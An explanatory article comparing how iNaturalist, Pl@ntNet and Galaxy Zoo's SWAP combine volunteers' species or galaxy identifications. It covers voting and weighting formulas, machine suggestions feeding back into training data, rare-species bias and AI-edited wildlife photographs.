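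iNaturalist then went further and separated the name at the top of the page, the Observation Taxon, from the community's verdict. If two people say genus *Homo* and a third says *Homo sapiens*, the Community Taxon stays at the genus, but the page shows *Homo sapiens*, the finest name that nobody has disputed. When iNaturalist announced this, the developer who wrote the post admitted that he and a colleague disagreed about it. The colleague saw no reason to hold back a name that no one had contradicted. The developer feared that careless identifiers would push more records towards wrong species. He did see one advantage, which was that fewer people might press "Agree" just to move a record along.

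Since 2 October 2025, the two names have had to match before a record can reach Research Grade. In the forum thread *Needs ID at subspecies*, a staff member added that older records keep their status until somebody changes them, for example by adding an identification or a vote.

The explicit question still left an ambiguity, which iNaturalist's Scott Loarie described in *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements* (June 2019). Someone who answers "ladybird family, and I disagree" usually means only that the beetle is not a seven-spotted ladybird, but the site also counts the answer as a rejection of every group between the family and that species, including the genus.

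A hypothetical example shows the drawback. The first person says seven-spotted ladybird. The second says ladybird family and disagrees with the first. Three more people then name another species in the same genus as the seven-spotted. If the site counted the second person as rejecting only the seven-spotted, the new species would have three supporters and one opponent, score 0.75 and become the verdict. Instead, the site counts the second person as also rejecting the genus and every species in it. The new species therefore scores 0.6, and the verdict stops at the genus. Two more people would have to name the new species for it to become the verdict.

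Loarie wrote that the narrow meaning was clearly the more common one and announced a new prompt that would offer both, but iNaturalist never built it. When a user asked about it about five years later, he said there were no plans to change how disagreements work. By then, another user had complained that the code did not work the way the interface described.

In iNaturalist's forum thread about the December 2025 survey, an identifier who had read the code described a typical failure. An observer accepts a computer suggestion for a taxon from another continent. A specialist in that group sees the mistake but does not know the local fauna, so they choose a very broad name, such as the order, and click "disagree". When somebody later supplies the right genus, the specialist's objection counts against it. The record may then stay at the order, where people who search for that genus are less likely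 to find it. Another user pointed to a project that collects records stuck in two-against-one disputes. It contains more than half a million records, though some are junk.

### How Pl@ntNet weights its users

Pl@ntNet wants to give more weight to people who name plants correctly, but it has no answer key to mark them against. It therefore estimates the plants' names from the users' skill and the users' skill from the plants' names, going back and forth until the two settle. The procedure that Lefort and colleagues describe has five steps:

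1. Give every user a starting weight of 0.74.
2. For each observation, add up the weights behind each proposed species. The species with the largest total becomes the provisional name.
3. Mark the observation as valid if the weight behind that name is at least 2 and makes up at least 0.7 of all the weight on the observation.
4. Count how many species each user has named in agreement with the provisional names, and work out a new weight from that count.
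5. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when nothing changes.

The formula for the weight, where n is the number of species the user has correctly named, is

weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

| Species correctly named (n) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 25 | 3.84 |
| 100 | 8.23 |
| 400 | 17.43 |

The count includes only different species, so a person who correctly names a thousand daisies of one species gets credit for one. For large n the formula is roughly a square root, so somebody with 400 species has only about twice the weight of somebody with 100. For small n the middle term lowers the weight. Lefort and colleagues wanted to separate people who try the app once from people who return. In their data, 310,564 of the 823,251 users had voted exactly once.

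A species counts in full if the user named it on an observation of their own that passed both thresholds. If they named it only on other people's observations, it counts for a tenth, because the observer saw more of the plant and its surroundings than the picture shows. But this puts some good botanists at a disadvantage. Someone who only reviews other people's pictures has to name about 80 species to earn the weight that an active observer gets for eight.

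In the first round, three people must agree to validate an observation, because two starting weights add up to only 1.48, below the threshold of 2. The people who observed the validated plants then earn their first credits. Two people who have each named two species correctly can validate an observation together, because their weights add up to just over 2. As more observations are validated, more people earn credit. Once a user has named eight species correctly, their weight passes 2, and their identification alone validates an observation if nobody objects. Lefort and colleagues call such users self-validating.

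Pl@ntNet runs the whole procedure every month, according to *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm using label aggregation*, an earlier paper by Lefort, Affouard and colleagues.

### Three newcomers and a botanist

Suppose three newcomers say that a plant is species A, and a botanist who has correctly named 100 species says it is B.

On iNaturalist, A has three agreements and one disagreement. It scores 0.75, passes and becomes the verdict.

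Pl@ntNet's first round gives the same answer, because everyone starts with a weight of 0.74. Species A has 2.23 of the observation's total weight of 2.97, or three-quarters, and the observation is valid as A. Once the procedure has counted the four people's identifications on other observations, the botanist's weight is 8.23, while the newcomers' combined weight is still 2.23. B now has 0.79 of the total weight, passes both thresholds and replaces A.

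If five newcomers named A, B's share of the weight would drop below 0.7 and the observation would stop being valid, though B would remain the provisional name. Twelve newcomers would switch the name to A, and 26 would make the observation valid as A. A single user with 25 species who disagreed with the botanist would also make the observation invalid, by reducing B's share to 0.68.

On iNaturalist, one more person would have to side with the botanist to return the record to "Needs ID", since three votes against two would give A a score of 0.6. Six people would have to join the botanist to make B the verdict, with seven votes out of ten.

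On one iNaturalist record, three people identified a white wading bird as a Great Egret, and a fourth identified it as a Snowy Egret. A majority vote would give Great Egret. *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2018) used a model that estimated each person's skill from their other identifications. The model rated the fourth person as highly skilled with these birds and chose Snowy Egret, which was correct.

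### A table of mistakes for each person

A single weight can't show that someone is excellent on orchids but hopeless on grasses, or that they reliably confuse two species. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating a table of errors for each person. The table has a row for every true answer and a column for every answer the person might give. Each cell holds a probability, such as the chance that this person calls a Snowy Egret a Great Egret. Even a wrong answer is then useful evidence if the person makes that mistake predictably, as in the Bayesian formula for bumblebees.

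The tables are too large to estimate reliably from the available votes. Pl@ntNet's data for south-western Europe include 11,425 species, so each user's table would have about 130 million cells, while the average user cast 11 votes. The tables for all 823,251 users would contain roughly 10^14 numbers to estimate from 9 million votes, or about 12 million unknowns per vote.

A large table of each person's confusions between species can give worse results than a single skill figure when each person has given few answers. Van Horn and colleagues had 288 people identify photographs of 69 bird species and collected, on average, less than one answer per person per species. When they combined the answers without computer vision, the model with one skill figure per person made the fewest errors, followed by the model with a figure for each species and then the model with the full table of confusions.

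The model uses the taxonomic tree to shrink its tables. People mostly confuse species with their close relatives, so the model keeps a small table for the species within each genus, another for the genera within each family, and so on. For the 1,572 species of North American birds in iNaturalist's database, this cuts the numbers needed per person from 2,471,184 to 22,472. The model loses some detail about people who get the genus wrong, but it can also use answers such as "some kind of heron".

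Their model also took into account that identifiers on iNaturalist can see earlier answers. Suppose there are only two possible species, A and B, and a person is right 80% of the time when working alone. An answer they give alone should multiply the odds of the species they name by four. Now suppose the record already lists A, and the person believes earlier identifiers are right 80% of the time. If the bird is A, what they see usually matches the record, and they say A 94% of the time. If it is B, what they see usually conflicts with the record, and they say A half the time. An answer of A therefore multiplies the odds of A by only 1.9, while an answer of B multiplies the odds of B by 8.5.

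When people tend to follow the name already shown to them, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their disagreement. This is a reason to give disagreement more weight, as iNaturalist's formula slightly does.

Van Horn and colleagues tested the models on 30,000 iNaturalist records of 30 bird species, with 98,849 identifications from 5,643 people. Allowing for the influence of earlier answers cut the full-table model's errors by 85%. The best version, which also used the tree, made 28 errors, 90% fewer than a majority vote. Some of those 28, including the egret, turned out to be mistakes in the reference answers.

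The test covered only 30 species of a popular group, with more than three identifications per record. It compared the models with a plain majority vote, not with iNaturalist's stricter rule. Loarie co-wrote the paper, but iNaturalist still counts everyone's identification equally.

### Testing the 99% result

Lefort and colleagues compared Pl@ntNet's rule with three others on the data from south-western Europe. One was a plain majority vote. Another weighted each person's vote by how often they agreed with the majority. The last, meant to represent iNaturalist's rule, accepted a name if at least two people had voted and at least two-thirds of them agreed.

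Nobody knows the correct name of every plant in the 6.7 million observations, so the researchers identified 98 users as expert botanists and treated their answers as correct. Only 26,811 observations, about 0.4%, had a vote from at least one of these experts.

| Rule | Matched the expert | Experts' species kept, disputed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | 99% | almost 90% |
| Weighted by agreement | 98% | 73% |
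| Majority vote | 97% | 71% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 41% |

For observations where people disagreed, the last column shows how many of the species experts had named remained after the identifications were combined. If a species is lost at this stage, the next model cannot learn to recognise it from those observations.

The two-thirds rule scored only 60% mainly because of how the researchers treated withheld verdicts. Whenever a rule withheld a verdict, they counted an error, since an expert had been able to name the plant. Only 17,125 of the test observations had two or more votes, and the two-thirds rule cannot give a verdict on the rest, so it could have scored 64% at most. Where it could give a verdict, it matched the expert about 94% of the time.

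Whether a withheld verdict should count as an error depends on what the data are for. Discarding three-quarters of the observations, as the two-thirds rule did over the whole dataset, would seriously hamper someone training a model on rare plants, but someone mapping an endangered species may prefer a missing record to a wrong one. On disputed observations, the two-thirds rule's verdicts were more reliable than those of the majority vote or the agreement-weighted vote, but less reliable than Pl@ntNet's.

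The high scores also need careful reading, because the experts' votes served as the answer key and the rules counted those same votes. On 9,686 test observations the expert was the only voter, and on another 15,862 everybody agreed with the expert. A majority vote cannot get any of these wrong, so it was certain to score at least 95%. The real test was the 1,263 observations where people disagreed, and the scores there were much lower. Lefort's slides on the project, *Cooperative data enrichment algorithms*, plot them on a scale from 55% to 80%.

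Pl@ntNet's rule did best on the disputed observations, without any information about who the experts were. This is good evidence that counting the species each person has identified picks out people whom other botanists regard as experts. It is much weaker evidence about how the rule performs on the vast majority of observations, which no expert has looked at. A stricter test would hide the expert's vote, apply each rule to the remaining votes, and compare the result with the expert's answer.

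The 60% also does not measure iNaturalist itself. The version Lefort and colleagues tested has no taxonomic tree, so a dispute between two species in one genus can end with no verdict, where iNaturalist would return the genus. It also accepts a score of exactly two-thirds, which iNaturalist does not. And the votes came from Pl@ntNet, where one trusted person's identification can be enough to make an observation valid. iNaturalist's users, by contrast, know that a record needs a second identification, and many of them spend their free time supplying it.

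The agreement-weighted rule can penalize experts, a weakness that its 98% does not show. A botanist who spends her time correcting common mistakes will often disagree with the majority, so her identifications will count for less. Lefort and colleagues argue that, with so many rarely seen species, weighting people by agreement would leave experts with less influence than the average user.

### Equal votes or earned votes

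iNaturalist's users have argued for years about whether experts should have more say. In *Implement an iSpot style reputation system*, a forum thread named after another wildlife site that scores its users, one person gave the example of Anthony Gill, whom they described as the world's expert on a family of small reef fish called dottybacks. They thought nobody should be able to outvote him. Someone replied that even the leading expert makes mistakes, and asked what would happen if the second-best expert in the world wanted to correct one. The first person conceded that no identification should be permanent but still thought that overturning a specialist should take a great deal of effort.

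Others worried about who would do the work. One expected a huge backlog while people earned their reputations, with more than 20,000 new observations arriving each day at the time. Another said that having an equal vote had encouraged them to start identifying and made them careful, because their mistakes counted as much as anyone's. If that is typical, a weighted system could lose some of the people it depends on, though we can't tell from the thread how many.

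As a compromise, one user suggested giving newcomers' identifications less weight until they had made, say, 25 correct ones for plants in their country. After that, everyone's identifications would count equally. This would deal with classmates who confirm one another's guesses, without ranking the experts.

Equal votes are also easier to follow. Anyone looking at an iNaturalist record can see how each person voted and recount the votes. In another forum thread, *Confidence Scores for IDs*, a user objected that a weighted consensus would not be "at all transparent" and that one vote per user was complicated enough already. Pl@ntNet's weighting is relatively simple, because it can be explained in terms of how many species a person has named. But nobody can check a verdict from the observation alone, since the weights depend on what the voters have done elsewhere. The name can change even when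 no one has touched the record, because the voters' weights have changed.

The case for letting users earn voting weight is strongest when only one active user knows a group of species. If a platform requires two identifications, an observation may wait indefinitely for a second person. On iNaturalist, the observer can supply the second identification by politely clicking "Agree", which hides the fact that the record depends on one person. Pl@ntNet at least makes that dependence explicit by letting a trusted user validate an observation alone.

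The published formula for how much to trust a user has some gaps. It counts the species a person has identified correctly and subtracts nothing for mistakes, so someone with 100 species right and 900 answers wrong has the same weight as someone with 100 right and none wrong. It also applies the same weight to every plant, so a person who has learned 100 garden flowers has a weight of 8.2 on sedges too.

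Self-validation makes this worse. Once a user has eight species, any new species they post is valid unless somebody objects, and a valid observation counts as another correct species, so their weight can keep growing from names that no one else has checked. With about 1.3 votes per observation, many observations will never get a second vote, and some of their names will have come from the model's own list. Votes on other people's observations also count towards a user's weight, even if the observation never becomes valid, so a user could in principle become self-validating by agreeing with the existing name on 80 different species. Lefort and colleagues do not report how often users gain weight in these two ways, and Pl@ntNet may have other safeguards. A simple safeguard would be to give credit only for species that another trusted user had confirmed.

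A platform can use different rules for different purposes. iNaturalist could keep equal votes for the public verdict and use a skill model to pick records for experts to recheck. Van Horn and colleagues ranked records by their model's estimate of how likely each was to contain an error. When they checked the second-ranked record, they found that the reference answer was wrong.

### What happens to the losing answer

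iNaturalist keeps an outvoted identification on the record's page, next to the name of the person who made it. If it lies on a different branch from the community's verdict, the site calls it a "Maverick". iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update* explains that this means the person is out of step with the community, not necessarily wrong. iNaturalist's *What if I disagree with someone's identification?* advises dissenters to add their own identification and explain it in a comment.

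Observers can also reject the Community Taxon on their own records. The page then shows the observer's name for the organism, but the record can reach Research Grade only if the community comes to agree with that name. If the observer's name and the Community Taxon are on different branches of the taxonomic tree, the record drops to "Casual".

People who use the data elsewhere see less of the disagreement. GBIF, an international database of species records that many researchers use, takes only Research Grade records from iNaturalist, so it usually excludes observations where identifiers split two to one between species. It can include an observation with a three-to-one split, but iNaturalist shares it under a single name.

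On Pl@ntNet, a dissenting vote lowers the winning name's share of the total weight. If the share falls below 0.7, the observation leaves the training set until other votes or new weights restore it. Otherwise, the model trains on the winning name. The losing votes remain in the database and can still change the verdict in a later month if the users who cast them are given more weight. Lefort and colleagues have also published the votes, without users' names, so other researchers can try a different rule on them.

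Keeping the individual answers made it possible to correct the egret's label. The reference data listed the bird as a Great Egret, but the fourth person's identification was still on file when Van Horn and colleagues ran their model.

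## How much should the machine's own vote count?

Neither iNaturalist nor Pl@ntNet formally counts its model as an identifier. The model still influences verdicts, because when a person accepts its suggestion without checking it, both sites count that as a human identification. On iNaturalist, this can supply one of the two identifications needed for Research Grade, and on Pl@ntNet a trusted user can validate an unchecked suggestion with one tap.

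### One opinion counted twice

Two matching identifications are strong evidence only if the two people could have made different mistakes. Suppose two people each name 90% of photographs correctly, and neither influences the other. Both are right on 81% of the photographs and both are wrong on 1%. If they always choose the same wrong name when both are wrong, they agree on 82%, and the name they share is right 98.8% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because two people who are both wrong often choose different names.

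Now suppose both people copy a model that is right 90% of the time. They agree on every photograph and are right on 90% of them. The records look the same as before, with two people behind each name, but at least eight times as many of the agreed names are wrong.

Real platforms fall somewhere in between. If both people copy the model on one photograph in five and work independently on the rest, up to 3.3% of the agreed names are wrong, compared with 1.2% when nobody copies.

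One copied identification does no harm in this calculation. If the observer accepts the model's suggestion and the second person identifies the species independently, the record still combines two separate identifications, the model's and the second person's. But the record counts the model's identification twice if the second person also copies it, or if the platform adds a vote for the model on top of the observer's.

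### Four ways to give the model a vote

Lefort and colleagues explored what would happen if Pl@ntNet's model voted openly. They tried four arrangements:

- The model is an ordinary user and earns its weight by naming species correctly.
- The model has a fixed weight of 1.7.
- The model has the same fixed weight, but its vote can only make an observation invalid.
- The model has the same fixed weight, but votes only when the probability it gives its answer is above a chosen threshold.

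The first arrangement goes wrong because Pl@ntNet's weights depend on how many different species a user has named. Most people vote on only a few plants, while the model can vote on every observation. Under the published formula, a botanist with 100 species has a weight of 8.2. A model that named each of the 11,425 species correctly at least once would have a weight of about 30, even if it earned only the reduced credit people get for plants they did not observe themselves.

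The model would also gain weight by agreeing with itself. When it outweighs the other voters on an observation, its answer becomes the provisional name. The procedure then marks that answer correct because it matches the name, so the model's weight rises and it decides more observations in the next round. The next model would then learn mostly from the last one's predictions. Lefort and colleagues call this a dangerous feedback loop that would defeat the purpose of having people and the model work together.

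The table applies the published thresholds to observations with one human vote. The model's weight as an ordinary user is roughly 30, as given above.

| Model's role | Newcomer: A, model: A | Newcomer: A, model: B | User with 8 species: A, model: B | Botanist with 100 species: A, model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | A, not valid | A, not valid | A, valid | A, valid |
| Ordinary user | A, valid | B, valid | B, valid | B, valid |
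| Fixed weight of 1.7 | A, valid | B, not valid | A, not valid | A, valid |
| Can only invalidate | A, not valid | A, not valid | A, not valid | A, valid |

Letting the model vote only when it is confident gives the same result as a fixed-weight vote if its probability is high enough, and the same result as no vote otherwise.

In the first column, the newcomer's 0.74 and the model's 1.7 add up to 2.44, which is enough to make the observation valid. But if the newcomer just tapped the first name on the model's list, the model has in effect voted twice, once openly and once through the newcomer, and the picture enters the training data without anyone having judged it.

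A model that can only invalidate avoids this, because its agreement doesn't count. People can also make the observation valid again by adding enough votes. But Lefort and colleagues point out that such a model can only cast doubt on a wrong name, not replace it with the right one, so they also tried letting the model vote when it was confident.

### Why the weight is 1.7

The model's fixed weight, w, must be less than 2, the total weight that a valid observation needs, so that the model cannot validate an observation alone. But w should be large enough for the model to cast doubt on an identification by one person who has not yet earned much trust.

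Suppose that person has weight u and the model disagrees. The person's name then has u / (u + w) of the total weight, and the observation stops being valid if this share is below 0.7:

u / (u + w) < 0.7, so w > u × 0.3 / 0.7

Lefort and colleagues took the extreme case of a user who has only just become able to validate observations alone, with u = 2. This gives w > 0.857, so the permitted range for w is about 0.86 to 2.

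To choose a value within this range, they considered the more than one million observations that have only two votes. They wanted the model to be able to invalidate a wrong name that two people had agreed on, even if each person had a weight of 1.95, just short of enough to validate an observation alone. Their combined weight would be 3.9, so w must be more than 3.9 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 1.67. They rounded this up to 1.7.

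With this weight, the model can suspend a name that five newcomers agree on, but not one that six agree on. It can suspend an identification by a single user credited with up to 26 species. It will also suspend correct identifications, especially of species it has never learned. It can't vote for those species, so every vote it casts on one of those plants counts against the right answer.

### The best result and its weak point

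Of the arrangements that Lefort and colleagues tested, letting the model vote only when its probability was at least 0.7 seemed to match the experts most closely and keep the most observations.

But the test used only observations with an expert's vote, and many experts presumably have enough weight for their identification to stand however the model votes. The model's vote, with its weight of 1.7, would more often decide the outcome when a newcomer has posted a plant and nobody else has voted.

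This arrangement also relies on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7 are correct. Lefort and colleagues found that the model was underconfident overall, so it was right more often than its probabilities implied. But on observations where people disagreed, it was overconfident in its highest-confidence predictions, which made up half of those observations. A rule that counts the model's vote only at high confidence would therefore count it when its confidence is least justified on disputed plants.

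Despite the good result, the researchers advise against using this rule without first recalibrating the model. They suggest temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every prediction, and a number below 1 raises it. But the model is underconfident on most plants and overconfident on disputed ones, so using one number to correct the overall underconfidence would make the overconfidence on disputed plants worse. Pl@ntNet would need to adjust the two groups separately.

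Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' photographs may also be better than most, because botanists have more practice and better equipment. The model's confidence could be off by a different amount on an ordinary user's blurry snapshot.

### How a wrong suggestion becomes training data

On iNaturalist, the model's errors can feed back into its training only through people. If the model suggests the wrong species, the observer accepts it and nobody corrects the record, the picture goes into the next training set under the wrong name. The new model then becomes a little more likely to suggest that name for similar pictures.

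A second identifier could break the loop, but iNaturalist doesn't require one for training. alex (2023), replying for the platform in *How are photos selected for CV training?*, said it prefers Research Grade records. That preference matters only when a species has more photographs than the model needs. If a species has barely enough, the model may be trained on unchecked records too.

The best-documented case concerns moths of the genus *Eucereon*. *A new computer vision model (v2.3) including 1,624 new taxa* (loarie, 2023), published in May, announced a model trained on data that iNaturalist had exported on 2 April. A user asked in the comments why the model included a species with only 12 Research Grade records and 29 photos. iNaturalist's alexshepard replied that people had recently worked hard to correct misidentified *Eucereon* records, and that the next model would probably drop *Eucereon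 chalcodon* in favour of related species.

The model had therefore learned a species partly from wrong labels, and people's corrections were about to remove that species from the model. The exchange does not show whether people had mislabeled the photos by accepting earlier suggestions or had made the mistakes themselves.

The evidence for the full loop comes from users' reports. One contributor to the forum thread *Don't use computer vision* described misidentifications that led to wrong suggestions and then to more misidentifications, and considered this a core problem. Another user, commenting on the 2023 model, reported that a single record with one identification was enough for the site to offer a species as "Seen Nearby", and that such errors multiplied quickly. Neither user had counted the errors. iNaturalist could get a rough count by checking how many of the wrong names that people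 later corrected carried the icon for a suggestion.

One defender of the model tested it on a genus of hoverflies and found that it identified about 80% of the records to the correct species. He doubted that users would have done better on their own when its suggestion was poor. That may be true of a single record, but beginners who guess for themselves make many different mistakes. A model can give thousands of people the same wrong name, and their records then look like agreement.

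### How identifiers clean up

iNaturalist's users keep a shared list of the species names that the model gives too freely, in the forum thread *Computer vision clean-up*. As a rule of thumb, a species belongs on it if about 100 records currently carry its name by mistake and the people who identify that group can't keep up. Contributors report, for example, that the model suggests one North American carpenter ant for any dark insect with six legs, and the common earthworm for worms too crushed for anyone to identify.

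The list also gives likely causes. A species may have had enough photographs to be included in the model when its lookalikes did not. Experts may be too few, or unable to tell the species apart in ordinary photographs. Sometimes the English name is misleading. iNaturalist once called a single species "red velvet mite", which made it look like the only mite of that kind.

To clean up a species, someone adds it to the list and, ideally, starts a discussion on the site with identification tips. Volunteers then go through the records under that name and add the correct species, or a broader group if the picture does not show enough. As the labels change, the species loses the training pictures that were mislabeled with its name, and its neglected relatives may gain them. People can also add photographs. The contributor who described the loop was trying to collect enough pictures of a local species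 that the model mistook for an ant.

The list probably understates the work involved. One user pointed out that he would never reach 100 errors for some species because he kept correcting them, so nobody would know he wanted help. Another replied that the guidelines already made an exception for people who felt overwhelmed or were tired of fixing the same mistakes.

iNaturalist has considered catching weak training data before it reaches the model. In 2023, alexshepard was worried about a beetle, *Costelytra brunnea*, that had enough photographs to qualify but only three observers and three identifiers. One person had made 98 of its 100 observations, nearly all within two months. A model might learn that person's camera and habits as much as the beetle. He said that if this turned out to harm the model, iNaturalist would probably have to set a minimum number of photographers and perhaps of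 identifiers.

Others objected to a minimum number of identifiers. The world expert may be the only person able to identify an obscure insect, and a minimum would just lead other people to add identifications supporting the expert's. A minimum number of photographers avoids this problem, although the model would take longer to learn species that few people ever find.

### Why rare species are most at risk

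A mistake that barely affects a common species can remove a rare one from the model. Suppose people take 100 pictures of a rare moth and, for 70 of them, accept the name of a common lookalike that already has 5,000 pictures. Only about 1.4% of the common moth's pictures are now wrong, but the rare moth has just 30 pictures left, too few for the model to learn it. The next version cannot suggest the rare moth, so people who photograph it will be even more likely to choose the common name.

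These numbers are invented, but contributors to the clean-up list describe something similar. One wrote that most of the problems he saw involved rarely seen European insects that the model mistook for related American species with many more photographs. He wanted the model to take location into account, which iNaturalist now does by default. According to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, combining the visual model with the Geomodel improves performance by as much as 20% in some cases. But most of the photographs come from North America and Europe, so the models still cover those continents much better than South America and Africa.

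Most species have too few pictures to begin with. Koch, Hogeweg and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Maximizing citizen scientists’ contribution to automated species recognition* that requiring at least 100 images per taxon would exclude 89% of the taxa pictured on a Norwegian reporting site. They valued this site partly because it had no built-in image recognition, so they would not be training their models on another model's output. Some users may still have consulted an identification app before posting.

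Species with few photographs also tend to be the hardest to identify. Koch, Hogeweg and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability bias in citizen science photographs*, trained models on 200 observations of each species, regardless of how many the Norwegian site held. The models still did better on bird species that people had photographed more often, and the same was true in seven of nine other groups, including butterflies and moths. Picture quality, body size and habitat did not explain the difference for birds. The researchers concluded that some species are easier for both people and models to recognise, so people report them more.

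This bias appeared on a site that had no machine suggestions. Suggestions could make it worse, because the species that most need correct new labels are the ones the model is least likely to name. Collecting more pictures will help, but Koch and colleagues warn that future gains may be smaller than past ones, since the missing species are missing partly because they are hard.

A platform can also change which species it puts on the list of suggestions. A list can include the right species for 95% of all photographs and still leave out every rare species, if rare species make up only 5% of the photographs. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, instead measure how often the list includes the right answer for each species, then average over species, so that a rare orchid counts as much as a daisy. They prove that, for a given average length,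 the best list by this measure includes the species with the highest scores on

score = p(species | picture) / p(species)

The top of the fraction is the probability of the species given the picture, and the bottom is the species' share of all pictures. Suppose the model gives a common plant a probability of 60% and a rare one 2%. If the common plant makes up 5% of all pictures and the rare one 0.01%, the common plant scores 12 and the rare one scores 200. The rare plant gets onto the list ahead of the common one, even though it is much less likely to be the answer.

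This gives an observer who has found the rare plant a chance to choose it. Ding and colleagues warn that when people label pictures using a model's recommendations and the model then learns from those labels, neglecting rare species can shrink the range of species it recognises. They connect this with model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they are trained on earlier models' output.

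But listing the rare species can also tempt people who have photographed the common plant to choose it. In a million pictures with the same proportions, 50,000 show the common plant and 100 show the rare one. If 1% of the people who photographed the common plant choose the rare name, they create 500 wrong records, five times the number of pictures that show the rare plant. A commenter on iNaturalist's 2023 model disliked that it suggested a rare, newly described species when the genus would have been safer. A list that includes rare species therefore needs good comparison pictures, and choosing a rare species should trigger a further check.

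### When AI changes the photograph

So far, the picture has been reliable and the identification uncertain, but AI image editors can change the picture before anyone identifies what it shows. In July 2026, Alexander Lees of Manchester Metropolitan University and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, published a commentary on this in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, "Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI".

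Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* describes the case that best shows the danger. A user posted what looked like the first red-winged blackbird, a North American species, found in Brazil. The photographer had photographed an epaulet oriole, a local species, and asked an AI tool to improve the picture, and the tool had added features of the blackbird. Lees and colleagues reproduced the effect by giving Google's Gemini a picture of an oriole with the instruction "make this look better". Gemini added a red flash to the wing, and the researchers thought the result might fool both an expert and an image-recognition model.

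Independent review does not protect against a misleadingly edited photograph. Two careful identifiers who have never seen each other's answers could both say "red-winged blackbird", because that is what the picture shows. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that people make mistakes independently, but here both mistakes come from the same photograph. To catch the error, reviewers would need to see the original file or know how the photographer had edited it.

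The Brazilian record also stood out because the bird was thousands of kilometres from its usual range. Reviewers would not have that clue if an edit changed one local species to another.

Lees thinks edits like this are much more common than wholly invented animals, but invented animals do appear. In *Synthetic Species in Practice*, Anderson (2026) documents a second AI-generated mantis on iNaturalist. The first had impossible anatomy, but the second was plausible enough that a non-specialist might not notice it was fake. Anderson, who has made more than 26,000 identifications on the site, noticed that its head, antennae and body patterns did not match any mantis he knew.

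Nobody knows how many altered pictures the platforms hold. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* reports that the researchers found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library in the United States and Brazil's WikiAves. Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000, including about 600 flagged as fully generated. These figures count only what people have noticed. The commentary concedes that "some or even many such images may go undetected" (quoted in Hawking, 2026, *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*).

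iNaturalist hides pictures that users flag as fully AI-generated. If users flag a picture as edited so heavily that it misrepresents the organism, the record only drops to "Casual", which keeps it out of the data for researchers. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports a further concern, that altered pictures could end up in the training data for identification models.

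"Casual" status alone may not prevent that. In the comments on the 2023 model, one participant said the pygmy hippopotamus was included, despite having only four Research Grade records, because the model also trained on about 140 records of zoo animals. Records of captive animals are "Casual" too. Unless iNaturalist separately excludes flagged pictures from training, the next model could still train on the edited oriole as an example of a red-winged blackbird.

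## Which cases can the machine settle, and which should people see?

A platform can let its model settle some pictures and keep people for the others, instead of giving the model a vote on every picture. Galaxy Zoo has a strong reason to try this, because it used to collect about 40 answers for each galaxy. At that rate, classifying the 314,000 galaxies in one of its catalogues would have taken around eight years, according to *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2022).

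A project needs a rule for when to retire an image, meaning when to stop collecting judgements on it. The simplest rule retires every image after the same number of judgements. This wastes people's time on obvious galaxies and may stop too soon on difficult ones.

### How SWAP retires an image

SWAP (Space Warps Analysis Pipeline) varies how many answers each image gets. It comes from Space Warps, a project on Zooniverse, the website that also hosts Galaxy Zoo. Space Warps searched for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant galaxies into arcs or rings. In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) adapted SWAP to the Galaxy Zoo question of whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc.

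SWAP needs some images that experts have already classified to estimate how reliable each volunteer is, whereas Pl@ntNet estimates this from the votes alone. For each volunteer, SWAP records how often they correctly identify featured galaxies and, separately, how often they correctly identify smooth ones.

Each image starts with a probability, say 50%, that the galaxy has features. Suppose every volunteer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the galaxy has features. Each answer of "featured" then multiplies the odds by four, as in the earlier example with two bird species. Three such answers raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, then 16:1, then 64:1, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98.5%.

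Beck, Scarlata and colleagues retired a galaxy as featured when its probability of being featured passed 99%, and as smooth when that probability fell below 0.4%. A fourth "featured" vote would take the galaxy in the example to 99.6% and retire it. If the fourth person voted "smooth" instead, the probability would drop back to 94% and the site would keep showing the galaxy to people.

A volunteer who answers at random does not change the probability that a galaxy is featured, however many images they classify, and one who is usually wrong shifts it away from the answer they gave. Keeping separate figures for featured and smooth galaxies also helps with a volunteer who reports features too often. If she says "featured" for 90% of featured galaxies but also for 40% of smooth ones, her "featured" multiplies the odds that a galaxy is featured by only 2.25, while her "smooth" divides them by six.

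SWAP's calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers do not see one another's answers, but most of them may still misclassify a disc with no spiral arms. SWAP uses each person's average reliability and does not account for how hard each galaxy is to classify, so it treats the same mistake by three people as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

### Replaying Galaxy Zoo 2

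Beck, Scarlata and colleagues tested SWAP on old votes from Galaxy Zoo 2, where galaxies had a median of 44 classifications each. Fifteen professional astronomers provided the known answers by labelling 3,496 of the galaxies. The researchers first gave SWAP each volunteer's answers on those galaxies, as if everyone had begun with a training session, then added the other votes day by day. They compared SWAP's classifications with the majority of all the original votes.

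| System | Days | Galaxies retired | Volunteers' answers | Match with original labels | Featured galaxies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo 2 as it ran | 430 | 285,962 | 14.1 million | – | – |
| SWAP | 92 | 226,124 | 2.3 million | 95.7% | 99% |
| SWAP with a machine classifier | 32 | 210,803 | 0.9 million | 93.1% | 94% |

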